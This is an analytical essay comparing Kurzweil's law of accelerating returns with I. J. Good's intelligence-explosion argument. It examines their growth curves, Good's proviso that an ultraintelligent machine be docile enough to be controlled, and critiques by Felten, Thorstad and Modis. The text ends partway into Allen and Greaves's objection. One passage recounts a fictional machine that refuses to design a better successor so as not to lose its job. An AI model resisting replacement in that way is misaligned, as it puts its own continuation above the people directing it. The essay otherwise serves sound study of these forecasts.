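# Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and Good's self-improving machines: two arguments for runaway progress

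## Two reasons to expect machines to outrun people

The law of accelerating returns is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage supplies better methods for the next. The intelligence explosion is the British statistician I. J. Good's name for the rapid rise in machine intelligence that would follow once machines design better machines. Both men concluded that machines will overtake people and that progress will then go faster than people can follow, and popular writing tends to call both ideas "the singularity". But Kurzweil argues by extending a curve he has measured, while Good works out what would happen if somebody built machines that could design better ones.

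### The two authors

Irving John Good (1916–2009) joined Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, in May 1941, just after finishing a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge. There he worked closely with Alan Turing on German naval ciphers. Stanley Kubrick later consulted him while making *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to the Guardian obituary *Irving John "Jack" Good*. Good spent most of his career on probability and statistics. His argument about machines appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper mostly about how groups of neurons might store meaning and how an artificial circuit might do the same.

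Kurzweil (born 1948) is an inventor and entrepreneur. A biographical note to his Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* credits his teams with a machine that read print aloud, the first character-recognition software that could read any typeface, and an early speech-recognition product. He came to forecasting through this work. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls noticing in the 1970s that most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time, and seldom because the laboratory cannot make them work. He therefore began to model how quickly electronics, memory and communications were improving, so that he could design products for the market that would exist when they launched. This required him to estimate dates, and his later forecasts also include many of them.

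### The two arguments

Kurzweil argues that people use each generation of tools to make the next, so better tools bring the next improvement sooner. A technology that gets cheaper also attracts more money, which speeds up its progress further. Any one paradigm (his word for a single technical approach, such as vacuum tubes or integrated circuits) eventually reaches its limits, but another replaces it and overall progress continues. He most closely follows price-performance, the computation per second that a fixed sum of money buys. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) he plotted it for 49 machines spanning the twentieth century and found it rising faster and faster. If the trend continues, it passes his estimate of the computing power of a human brain. He also expected brain science to supply the software by the mid-2020s, which would bring machines to human level by the end of that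 decade. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives the two dates he has repeated most: 2029 for an AI that can do whatever any person can do, and 2045 for the Singularity.

Good's argument starts from an imagined ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, rather than from a growth curve. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine would be better at it than the people who built it, and could design a machine better than itself. Its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but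 had not followed up its most disturbing consequences. Good did not try to describe the later machines either, since ultraintelligent machines would design them, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### Extending a trend and reasoning from a mechanism

Trend extrapolation means forecasting by extending a measured curve, without needing to know what produces it. For example, a child grows about six centimetres a year between the ages of four and ten, so a parent who marks the child's height on a door frame every birthday can extend the trend to predict the height at eleven fairly accurately. Extending the same line to the thirtieth birthday, however, wrongly predicts a height of over two and a half metres.

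If a lit candle stands under a curtain and the flame touches the cloth, the cloth will catch fire, and the burning part will heat the part above it. We can predict this without a record of earlier fires in the room, and forty years without one would be no reassurance. But we can't tell from this reasoning when the flame will reach the curtain, or whether it ever will. The prediction could also be wrong, because the curtain may smoulder for a minute and go out.

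Good argues from a mechanism, in which a machine better than people at designing machines could design still better ones. Kurzweil extrapolates from measurements of past progress, though he also offers a reason for the trend to continue, which is that each generation of tools helps build better ones. He uses this feedback to explain why the curve exists, but he gets his dates from the measurements.

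Different evidence would therefore count against each man. The end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would not by itself do much to weaken Kurzweil's argument. He expected it to end by 2019 and counted it as only the fifth paradigm in a longer series. A critic would have to show that price-performance was levelling off and that no new paradigm was taking over. Vinge described in advance how that might happen. Hardware curves would flatten in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that kept them rising, and the result would be very powerful computers that never "wake up". A critic could also accept the curve but deny that it measures progress towards human-level AI. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the intelligence explosion, suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight,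 and that Moore's law would not solve it. If so, Kurzweil's date for human-level machines could be badly wrong even if the curve continued as he drew it.

The Institute could say this and still expect an intelligence explosion, because Good's argument does not depend on hardware continuing to improve. One way to undermine his argument is to show that nobody can build the machine he supposes. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had both argued against machine minds, and Vinge granted that if they were right the runaway might never come. The other way is to show that the cycle of self-improvement would die out. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI who sides with Good, compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 0.9, one improvement leads to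 nine more in total and the process stops. At 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred. Good's reasoning shows that a better designer *could* design a better machine, but it gives little indication of how much harder each step is than the last, so it does not establish whether the true average is above or below one.

Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, so his guess about timing was wrong. His conditional argument doesn't depend on that date, but this makes it awkward as a forecast, since no particular year can prove it wrong. Kurzweil's claims are easier to check because anyone can compare them with the machines on sale.

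### Three shapes of growth

How fast "runaway" progress would be depends on the shape of the growth. In exponential growth, a quantity increases by a constant factor in each unit of time, so its doubling time never changes. In Kurzweil's example, the owner of a lake sees lily pads covering less than one per cent of the water, thinks they are harmless and goes on holiday. While he is away, the pads double seven times, a 128-fold increase at a constant percentage rate, and he returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead.

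Double exponential growth is growth whose exponent itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time shrinks as the years pass. If the doubling time starts at ten years and halves every decade, then a century later the quantity doubles about every three and a half days, though it is still finite on any given date. Kurzweil claims that computing grows this way. By his count, its doubling time fell from three years in the early twentieth century to one year by 2001.

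In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, then an unlimited number of doublings fits into twenty years, and the quantity passes every finite value before the twenty years are up. The end of that period is a finite-time singularity, the date at which a growth equation gives an infinite value. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying before that date. Good's loop would grow this way if each machine were twice as capable as the last and took half as long to design its successor, but he did not claim that it would.

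### What "singularity" means

Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, often by growing without limit. Kurzweil's example is one divided by *x*, which exceeds any number one can write down as *x* shrinks towards zero. He says that growth rates in his Singularity stay finite, and that the change will look like a break only to people who have not enhanced their own minds with technology. *Machines of Loving Grace* traces the name to a function that shoots off towards infinity and identifies that function with the rate of progress. This is a fair account of the metaphor, but the exponential trend that the same passage attributes to Kurzweil never reaches infinity.

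Vinge used "singularity" in yet another sense, to mean a limit to knowledge, the point at which "our models must be discarded". He borrowed the image from the centre of a black hole.

### How the arguments reached their readers

Good had the idea well before he named it. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, Muehlhauser (2012) finds the mechanism in a 1959 text by Good. The 1965 paper grew out of talks Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note of his that the blog flyingpenguin reproduces in *Good 1964*.

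The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In a 1950s conversation that his colleague Stan Ulam later reported, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology as approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge took up the term in a short piece for Omni magazine in January 1983, the earliest use that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction records in its entry *Singularity*. He set out his full case at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In a 2001 interview that the Dictionary quotes, he distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, saying that the fundamental cause was technology creating something smarter than people and that very advanced technology without this was not the same thing.

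Vinge took the idea of runaway self-improvement from Good, but he estimated when it would start from the steady improvement of computer hardware, much as Kurzweil did. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He added his own claim that nobody can predict what happens afterwards.

Kurzweil developed his law during the 1990s. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* came out in 1999, the essay on the law in 2001 and *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. The essay mentions Good in a single sentence, in a short history of the word "singularity", and the 2005 book quotes part of his argument at the head of a section. In 2007 Yudkowsky sorted the field into three schools, represented by Kurzweil, Vinge and Good, and complained that people kept mixing the schools up. Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in 2024.

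Yudkowsky wrote that the milder versions of the three positions support one another, but the strong versions tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, assumes that their arrival doesn't affect the pace of progress. As Yudkowsky read Good's argument, the pace would change because the designers would then think at the speed of transistors rather than neurons.

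The first question is how fast progress would go under each argument once machines do the designing. The second is how dangerous it would be, since Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, while Good's hope for a good outcome depends on the machine being docile. The third is why so many readers conflated the two arguments, when Kurzweil's rests on a century of measurements and Good's doesn't depend on any.

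## Good's 1965 argument

Good's argument takes up three sentences of a paper nearly sixty pages long. They open a section on what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth, which mattered to him because he expected the first one to be extremely expensive. Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
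2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.
4. Each better machine could design one that is better still.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

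Good spells out every step except the fourth, which the word "explosion" implies. He also doesn't say what his "even better machines" would be better than. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills this gap by arguing that a machine better than people at designing machines can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself. This assumes that people can't design the best possible machine themselves.

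Good's proviso that the machine be docile applies only to his claim about the last invention. He expected the explosion whether or not the machine was docile, but people could stop inventing only if they kept the machine under control. Quotations often omit this condition. Chalmers ends his quotation just before it, and Kurzweil also shortens the passage.

Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers includes such unwillingness, along with disasters and deliberate prevention, among the things that could stop machines from using their abilities. He claims only that superintelligence will follow if no such obstacle prevents it.

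### No growth rate and no curve

Good does not say how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long it would take to design. He comes closest to giving a speed in his 1962 chapter *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He predicted an "explosive" development in science, defined in a note as far faster than anything that had happened before in any science, and expected medicine to make giant strides every month. The chapter's one forecast of exponential growth is about human programmers, whose work on AI he expected to grow exponentially for about eight years because they could now change a program in minutes rather than weeks.

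Good's argument does not depend on hardware trends either. He promises "no reference to transistors, diodes, and cryogenics" in the 1965 paper, but he does discuss hardware when asking how people might build the first machine. He thought large computers would surely run at a billion pulses per second by 1980. But the human cortex has about five billion neurons working in parallel, so he thought the machine would probably need a vast number of components working at once, perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters.

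### When Good expected the machine

Good gives no calculation for his twentieth-century estimate, which appears in the paper's conclusions, a section he describes as mainly his own opinions. In the 1962 chapter, he guessed 1978, "for what it is worth". He also estimated a cost, based on ten billion neurons in the cortex with perhaps a hundred branches each, but added that it might be too high because electronic components would work about a million times as fast as neurons. He never explained how he got from the neuron count to the year.

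The 1965 paper suggests why Good might have become less willing to name a year. He estimated that simulating all of a brain's neurons might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He took a published estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and valued the machine at a million times as much, though he conceded that the value might be negative. Yet he doubted that anyone would put up more than £100 million before the machine existed. He hoped that by about 1980 people working closely with computers would achieve enough to attract large grants. His date therefore depended on funding as well as engineering, and he had no trend from which to predict either.

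### The missing premise

Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and designs a successor that scores 150. The successor designs a machine that scores 175, and the next scores 187.5. Each gain is half the one before. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as Good's steps require, but none reaches 200.

Good's argument for an explosion needs a further premise, that each gain in design ability leads to another gain large enough and soon enough to keep the process going. Without it, he has shown only that machines would keep getting better, and his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. It is unknown how much extra thinking power a machine gains by using its present thinking power to improve itself. Yudkowsky (2013) calls this quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

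A self-sustaining process can still be slow. Yudkowsky extends his chain-reaction comparison to the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes, slowly enough for the physicists to watch it for 28 minutes and then shut it down. It was this slow because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same ratio on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

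Good had some reasons to expect high returns, but they cover only the first steps. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one, they could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. In the 1962 chapter he started lower, with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a human baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, but matching the baby Newton's would add only a small percentage to that. People would then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

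Good also considered how returns might fail. In a note to the 1962 chapter, he suggested that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as businesses and countries can grow too large. He thought there were better explanations for why people are not cleverer, for example that a larger head would make them top-heavy. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for tasks such as finding information, but he thought it "odds on" that there was none. This is a reasonable bet, but it doesn't justify the word "unquestionably", which he used in both texts.

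### Felten's comparison with chess

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, challenged that word in January 2018 on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He cited the record of computer chess. Chess players have Elo ratings, defined so that a player rated 100 higher than an opponent can expect to win 64 per cent of the points in their games. Over more than thirty years, computing power grew exponentially and chess algorithms improved at a similar rate, but the ratings of the best programs rose in an almost straight line.

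Felten asked what would happen if each doubling of a machine's intelligence added only a fixed amount to its performance as a designer of machines. Intelligence would then grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm: d*I*/d*t* = *c* log *I*, where *I* is intelligence, *t* is time and *c* is a constant. Eventually, *I* would grow roughly as *t* log *t*.

With these returns, a thousandfold rise in intelligence, from a million units to a billion, would make progress only one and a half times as fast, because the logarithm rises from 6 to 9. If progress were proportional to intelligence, the same rise would make it a thousand times as fast. Felten says that growth along *t* log *t* is barely more than linear. Between year 100 and year 1,000, intelligence would increase fifteenfold, compared with tenfold if growth were linear. The machines would still improve themselves forever, but too slowly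 for an intelligence explosion.

Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo ratings is really exponential growth in quality. Felten replied in a follow-up post in Freedom to Tinker's *Archives for January 2018* (2018). He agreed that exponentiating every rating gives a scale that predicts results equally well, and that the same programs improve exponentially on that scale. The same can be done with any measure that rises in a straight line. But he thought Elo was the natural scale for chess, because officials chose it long before this dispute and the US Chess Federation divides players into equal 200-point classes.

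This is a fair defence of Elo for chess, but there is no agreed equivalent for skill at designing machines, so the same history can look linear or exponential depending on the scale chosen. The dates on which machines first manage particular tasks are a better test, because they do not depend on the scale. In an intelligence explosion, the gaps between such achievements would shrink from decades to months.

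Felten also pointed out that chess has a ceiling, because no player can do better than perfect play. He cited research that put perfect play at a rating of about 3600. At the time, the program Stockfish was rated around 3400 and Google DeepMind's AlphaZero perhaps 3500. Ratings had historically risen by about 50 points a year, so he expected them to flatten within a few years. Machine design presumably has limits too, but they may be much further away. Chalmers accepts that physics limits both speed and intelligence, but thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near those limits.

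Yudkowsky takes his evidence from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though one might have expected it to if each improvement in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence also concerns brains improved by natural selection, and a brain that redesigns itself might face quite different returns.

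Chess and evolution therefore support opposite conclusions, and neither involves a machine that designs its successor. Felten admitted that nobody can be sure that machine design resembles chess, but he found it "very plausible" based on his knowledge of complexity theory, the study of how much more computers can achieve with more resources. He concluded that believers in the explosion have to explain why design would do better. He is right, but the explosion could still happen even if nobody has proved that it will.

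### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts the claims about what happens next. Defenders of the hypothesis usually have in mind machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people or, in Chalmers's version, as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. To reach that level, growth has to keep accelerating. Even steady exponential growth may be too slow. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

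Thorstad expects research to get harder as it proceeds, and compares it to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law continued only because companies kept adding money and researchers.

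However, Moore's law continued. Falling productivity means that each researcher achieves less, but total progress can hold steady or speed up if research effort grows quickly enough. In Good's loop the machines supply this effort, so the outcome depends on whether their effort grows faster than the problems get harder. Researchers describe this balance with a number called the returns exponent. Thorstad replies that even a modest decline in productivity becomes very large when compounded over many rounds.

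He also argues that a single bottleneck could hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's work can be made faster and the remaining tenth cannot, the program can never run more than ten times as fast. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, which nobody can speed up a thousandfold overnight. Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent system will look for ways around an obstacle, whereas a heap of uranium bricks will not push out the rod that holds back its reaction. The system might, for example, rewrite its own software or buy more existing computers before it needed a new factory. This makes an early burst of progress more plausible, but later progress would still depend on factories.

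Like Felten, Thorstad notes that exponential increases in computing have brought at best linear gains on tasks such as chess, protein folding and weather prediction. He adds that transistor counts on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, while few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He invited his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible one. This counts heavily against anyone who infers an intelligence explosion from transistor counts. Good did not make that inference. His argument depends on how well a machine can design machines, which none of these tasks measures directly.

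Thorstad is most convincing when he examines other authors' evidence for the missing premise. Chalmers argued that small differences in ability lead to large differences in what people design, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person designs nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

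The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that machines had been doubling in capability every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, which would mean improvement gets easier as machines get better. But Thorstad points out that the effort behind Moore's law had risen enormously. So neither author gives good evidence that high returns would last.

Good's argument may not need constant or rising returns to last. Thorstad concedes that early research often brings such returns, and that falling productivity may be no great obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor 50 per cent more capable than itself, and each later percentage gain is a tenth smaller than the last, falling to 45 per cent, then 40.5. Despite these diminishing returns, after ten rounds the latest machine is about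 sixteen times as capable as the first, and the series levels off at a little under ninety times. This is not the sustained acceleration that Thorstad criticises, but it would still leave people far behind, because Good defines even the first machine as far more capable than any person.

A defender of this shorter explosion still has to show that returns would be high when the first such machine appeared. By then, human researchers would have spent decades finding the easier improvements. A machine that far surpassed them might find many that they had missed, or most of the remaining ones might be hard even for it. Good also gave no figure for how long each machine would need to design and build the next, so ten rounds could take a week or a century.

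## Kurzweil's law and the curves behind it

Good left open how much each improvement in a designer would speed up the next one. Kurzweil thought he could answer a similar question from history. People have used tools to make better tools for tens of thousands of years, and he set out to measure how quickly the improvements came.

### The law step by step

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil stated the law in terms of order and time: "As order exponentially increases, time exponentially speeds up" (quoted in Goodreads' *The Age of Spiritual Machines Quotes*). Time speeds up in the sense that the gaps between important events get shorter. By order he means how well information fits a purpose, which in biological evolution is survival. Order differs from complexity, because a theory that joins several separate ideas into one can be simpler than they were and still serve its purpose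 better, as he explained in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004). Under the second law of thermodynamics, disorder in a closed system cannot decrease, but Kurzweil answered that order can build up in some places while disorder increases overall.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil broke the process into steps: better methods build the next stage, returns such as speed and cost-effectiveness grow exponentially, success attracts resources, and new paradigms replace exhausted ones. DNA, for example, gave living things a way to record the results of evolution's experiments, and engineers now use computers to design computers. In the 1940s the computer industry was a handful of projects, but by 2005, Kurzweil wrote, its revenue had passed a trillion dollars and its research budgets had grown to match. He attributes the double exponential growth of computing to this extra money. He later argued that a new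 paradigm should arrive in time because engineers feel more pressure to develop one when they can see the current approach nearing its end.

The law therefore concerns the pace of change in general. The critic Edward Rothstein, speaking in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), found this more startling than Kurzweil's predictions about thinking machines, but his interest depended on whether anyone could formalise the relationship between order and speed. This is still difficult because order in Kurzweil's sense has no agreed unit. Kurzweil measured other things instead, mainly computer speed per dollar and the time between historical events.

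### A feedback loop with people in it

Kurzweil's feedback loop is much wider than Good's. It runs through laboratories, factories, customers and investors, and people make decisions at every point.

Kurzweil's loop also doesn't require machines to reach human level, whereas Good's explosion cannot begin until someone builds a machine that designs machines better than people do. On Kurzweil's account, the acceleration began with the first living things, and every better tool adds to it. A program that can only help engineers route the wires on a chip still speeds up the loop a little.

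Human level still matters to Kurzweil as a stage in machine development. In the 2001 essay, he wrote that a computer which reaches it will "necessarily soar past it". His reasons were speed, memory and the ease of copying, none of which requires a machine to design its successor. Computers can copy what they have learned to one another, whereas a person who learns French cannot transfer the knowledge to a friend. Kurzweil's team spent years teaching one research computer to recognise continuous speech, and any personal computer could then load the result in seconds.

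People could eventually slow the loop down because they think at a fixed speed. Kurzweil concedes that unenhanced people will not be able to keep up, so the acceleration can continue only if enhanced people or machines take over from them.

A loop that runs through civilisation also depends on civilisation surviving. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* criticises Kurzweil for lacking a sense of the tragic, and recalls how close Kennedy and Khrushchev came to nuclear war in October 1962. Kurzweil is impressed by how smooth his curves are despite the chaotic human events behind them. In his 2005 book, he notes that internet use grew steadily through the stock market boom of 1997–2000 and the crash that followed. This is good evidence that the trend did not depend on investors' mood. But it is little help in predicting how the trend would respond to a nuclear war, since nobody would have been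 plotting computer prices in 1963 if the crisis had led to one.

### Forty-nine calculating machines

The best evidence for the law comes from computing. Kurzweil rated his 49 machines by the instructions per second that each delivered for $1,000, after adjusting for inflation. They span five paradigms:

1. electromechanical calculators, like those that processed the 1890 United States census;
2. relays, the electrical switches in a wartime codebreaking machine;
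3. vacuum tubes, as in the computer that predicted Eisenhower's election victory for the broadcaster CBS;
4. separate transistors, as in the machines used for the first space launches;
5. integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip.

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Kurzweil's points curved upwards because the doubling time of speed per dollar was shrinking. It was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by about 2001. Over forty years, doubling every three years brings roughly a 10,000-fold improvement, while doubling every year brings a trillionfold one. The industry took ninety years to reach its first million instructions per second for $1,000, and by 2001, according to Kurzweil, it was adding another million every day.

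Kurzweil picked the machines himself, so he might have picked ones that fitted his curve. However, the roboticist Hans Moravec compiled a different set, and Kurzweil (2007) told an audience that it showed the same progression. Moravec had also predicted machines that would exceed human intelligence, so he was not a sceptic, but two people choosing different computers are unlikely to produce the same long rise by accident. Famous machines also tend to be among the best of their time, which suits a chart meant to track the most advanced computers.

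The evidence that the doubling time will keep shrinking is weaker. Doubling times of three years, two years and one year fit a rate that accelerates forever, but they also fit one that sped up during the twentieth century and then held steady. The difference becomes large over a few decades. Between 2001 and 2045, doubling every year gives about an 18-trillion-fold improvement, while doubling every two years gives about a four-million-fold one. Kurzweil fitted equations to the points and projected them forward, but a good fit to past data cannot show whether the acceleration will continue.

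To predict a date for machine intelligence from the curve, Kurzweil had to estimate the brain's computing speed. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection to get 20 million billion calculations per second. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. He acknowledged that other estimates of the brain differ widely, but argued that even a large error would move the date by only a few years. This is true of the hardware, since an estimate that is a thousand times too low would delay the date by only about ten years if computing power per dollar doubles every year.

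### From the first cells to the World Wide Web

Kurzweil's case for acceleration before computers rests on a chart of milestones. It begins with the origin of life and runs through mammals, upright walking, agriculture and printing to the personal computer. Kurzweil plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, with both axes logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line. Two billion years separate the origin of life from the first complex cells, but only fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web.

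Any such chart depends on who chooses the events. Kurzweil could have filled the last century with inventions and left out equally important ones from the Middle Ages. Anticipating this objection, he combined fifteen lists from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The line became thicker, because the lists differ in their dates and events, but it kept its slope. He also used the work of physicist Theodore Modis, who had grouped the events from thirteen lists into 28 clusters and found the same pattern.

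Combining lists removes the quirks of individual authors, but not a bias they all share. Modern writers know far more, and care more, about the last five hundred years than about any five hundred years in the Stone Age. Kurzweil's fifteen lists are also not all independent, since two are by Modis.

The axes make the problem worse. One shows how long ago each milestone occurred, and the other shows the gap before the next one. The gap can never be the longer of the two, because the next milestone has already happened. Suppose a historian picks one event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million and so on down to ten years ago. The gaps are 900 million years, 90 million years, 9 million years and so on, which gives a straight line. A historian in 1500 could have chosen events in the same way and drawn an equally straight line ending in 1500. Part of Kurzweil's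 line may therefore come from how people remember the past.

Some of the acceleration is surely real. For most of the history of life there were only single-celled organisms, and no choice of milestones would put anything like the industrial revolution in that period. But the chart is much better evidence that change has sped up than it is for any particular rate. It also doesn't show that the same cause was at work throughout, since natural selection produced the early milestones and people produced the later ones deliberately.

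Kurzweil also writes that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve", the point at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and then explosive. But an exponential curve has no special bend. If you draw one over any period and scale the chart to fit its highest value, the steep part appears near the right-hand edge. The technology writer Kevin Kelly criticised Kurzweil's reasoning about exponential growth in "The Singularity Is Always Near". In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) replied that the name "singularity" refers to the event horizon around a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside, and not to a point of infinity. This clarifies the metaphor, but a horizon set by how far people can see may move forward as they do.

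### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known prediction, which *Machines of Loving Grace* also quotes, is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress rather than 100, measured at the rate of progress in 2000. The figure comes from his claim that the rate of paradigm shifts now doubles every decade.

If the rate doubles during each decade, it reaches 2 by the end of the first, 4 by the end of the second and 1,024 by the end of the tenth. Counting every decade as though its closing rate had applied throughout gives:

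10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

This overstates the total, because the rate gets to its closing value only at the end of each decade. Counting each decade at its opening rate gives half as much, 10,230 years. If the rate rises smoothly, we have to add up the progress made at every moment, which means integrating 2^(*t*/10) from year 0 to year 100:

(10 / ln 2) × (1,024 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

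Kurzweil seems to have counted each decade's progress at its closing rate. In both the essay and the book, he says that a century of progress at the rate of 2000 will take only 25 calendar years. Closing rates give exactly that total, with 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the next five years. With smooth growth it would take about 30 years.

Some of Kurzweil's figures conflict. In the 2005 book, he also expects twenty years of progress by 2014 and another twenty in the following seven years, for a total of forty by 2021. Completing a century's worth by 2025 would then require sixty years of progress in four years, which is fifteen times the rate of 2000. His doubling would have raised the rate less than sixfold by then.

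These errors are small compared with the effect of the doubling time. If the rate doubles every twenty years instead of every ten, smooth growth gives about 900 years of progress over the century, less than a sixteenth of 14,800.

Some of Kurzweil's own statements fit the slower rate better. In the 2001 essay, he says that a paradigm shift took a century or two around the year 1000 and only a few years by 2001. If "a few" means three, and shift times halved every decade of the twentieth century, a shift would have taken about 3,000 years in 1900, far longer than his figure for the year 1000. Even if a shift took a hundred years in 1900, a high estimate because technology had supposedly been speeding up since 1000, shift times halved only about five times during the century, or once every twenty years.

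Kurzweil says only that the pace is "currently" doubling every decade, so he might reply that the doubling has sped up. But then the ten-year figure describes a short recent period, and he is extending it over a hundred years. He also equates the whole twentieth century with about twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, which is the result if the rate doubled every decade from 1900 and each decade is counted at its closing rate. The figure of 20,000 years illustrates exponential growth vividly, but it depends too heavily on its assumptions to serve as a forecast.

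### When growth curves flatten

Modis, whose clusters Kurzweil used, disagreed with his conclusion. He argued that growth of this kind follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off near a ceiling. Rabbits that reach a new country, for example, multiply exponentially until they run short of food and space.

The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, has a ceiling of 1,000 and would double every year if nothing held it back. After five years on a standard S-curve it reaches 31, whereas unlimited doubling would give 32. Ordinary measurement error would hide that difference, so a forecaster with only those five years of data could not tell which curve the quantity was following. After ten years it reaches 506 instead of 1,024, and after thirteen it reaches 891 instead of 8,192.

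Kurzweil accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve, but he expects a new paradigm to take over whenever the old one flattens. Computing had already changed paradigms four times by 2001. He expected the sixth paradigm to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes (tiny cylinders of carbon atoms), and pointed out that the brain already uses all three dimensions, while chips at the time were flat.

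He also argues that technology will not run out of resources the way rabbits run out of grass. The relevant resources, in his view, are the growing stock of methods and the variety of new problems and markets. He grants that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but calculates that this limit will not matter until after the twenty-first century.

Computing has successfully moved to a new paradigm four times, but this doesn't show that another will always be available when needed. Pressure makes researchers try harder, which helps only if there is a new paradigm to find. Thorstad's figures on falling research productivity suggest that the same amount of progress can come to require much more effort.

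Kurzweil also applies the law to all of technology, although he says he can measure it precisely only in information-based technologies. His examples include computer memory, DNA sequencing and the growth of the internet. Exceptions are easy to find elsewhere. Airliners became much faster in the first half of the twentieth century, but most now cruise at about the same speed as the first generation of large passenger jets. Engineers know how to build faster aircraft, but passengers will rarely pay for the extra speed, so no new paradigm has continued the curve.

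### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made a different objection in October 2011. Their article in *MIT Technology Review*, "The Singularity Isn't Near", appeared shortly before a conference on the Singularity in New York. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* described the argument at the time as one about when the Singularity would happen.

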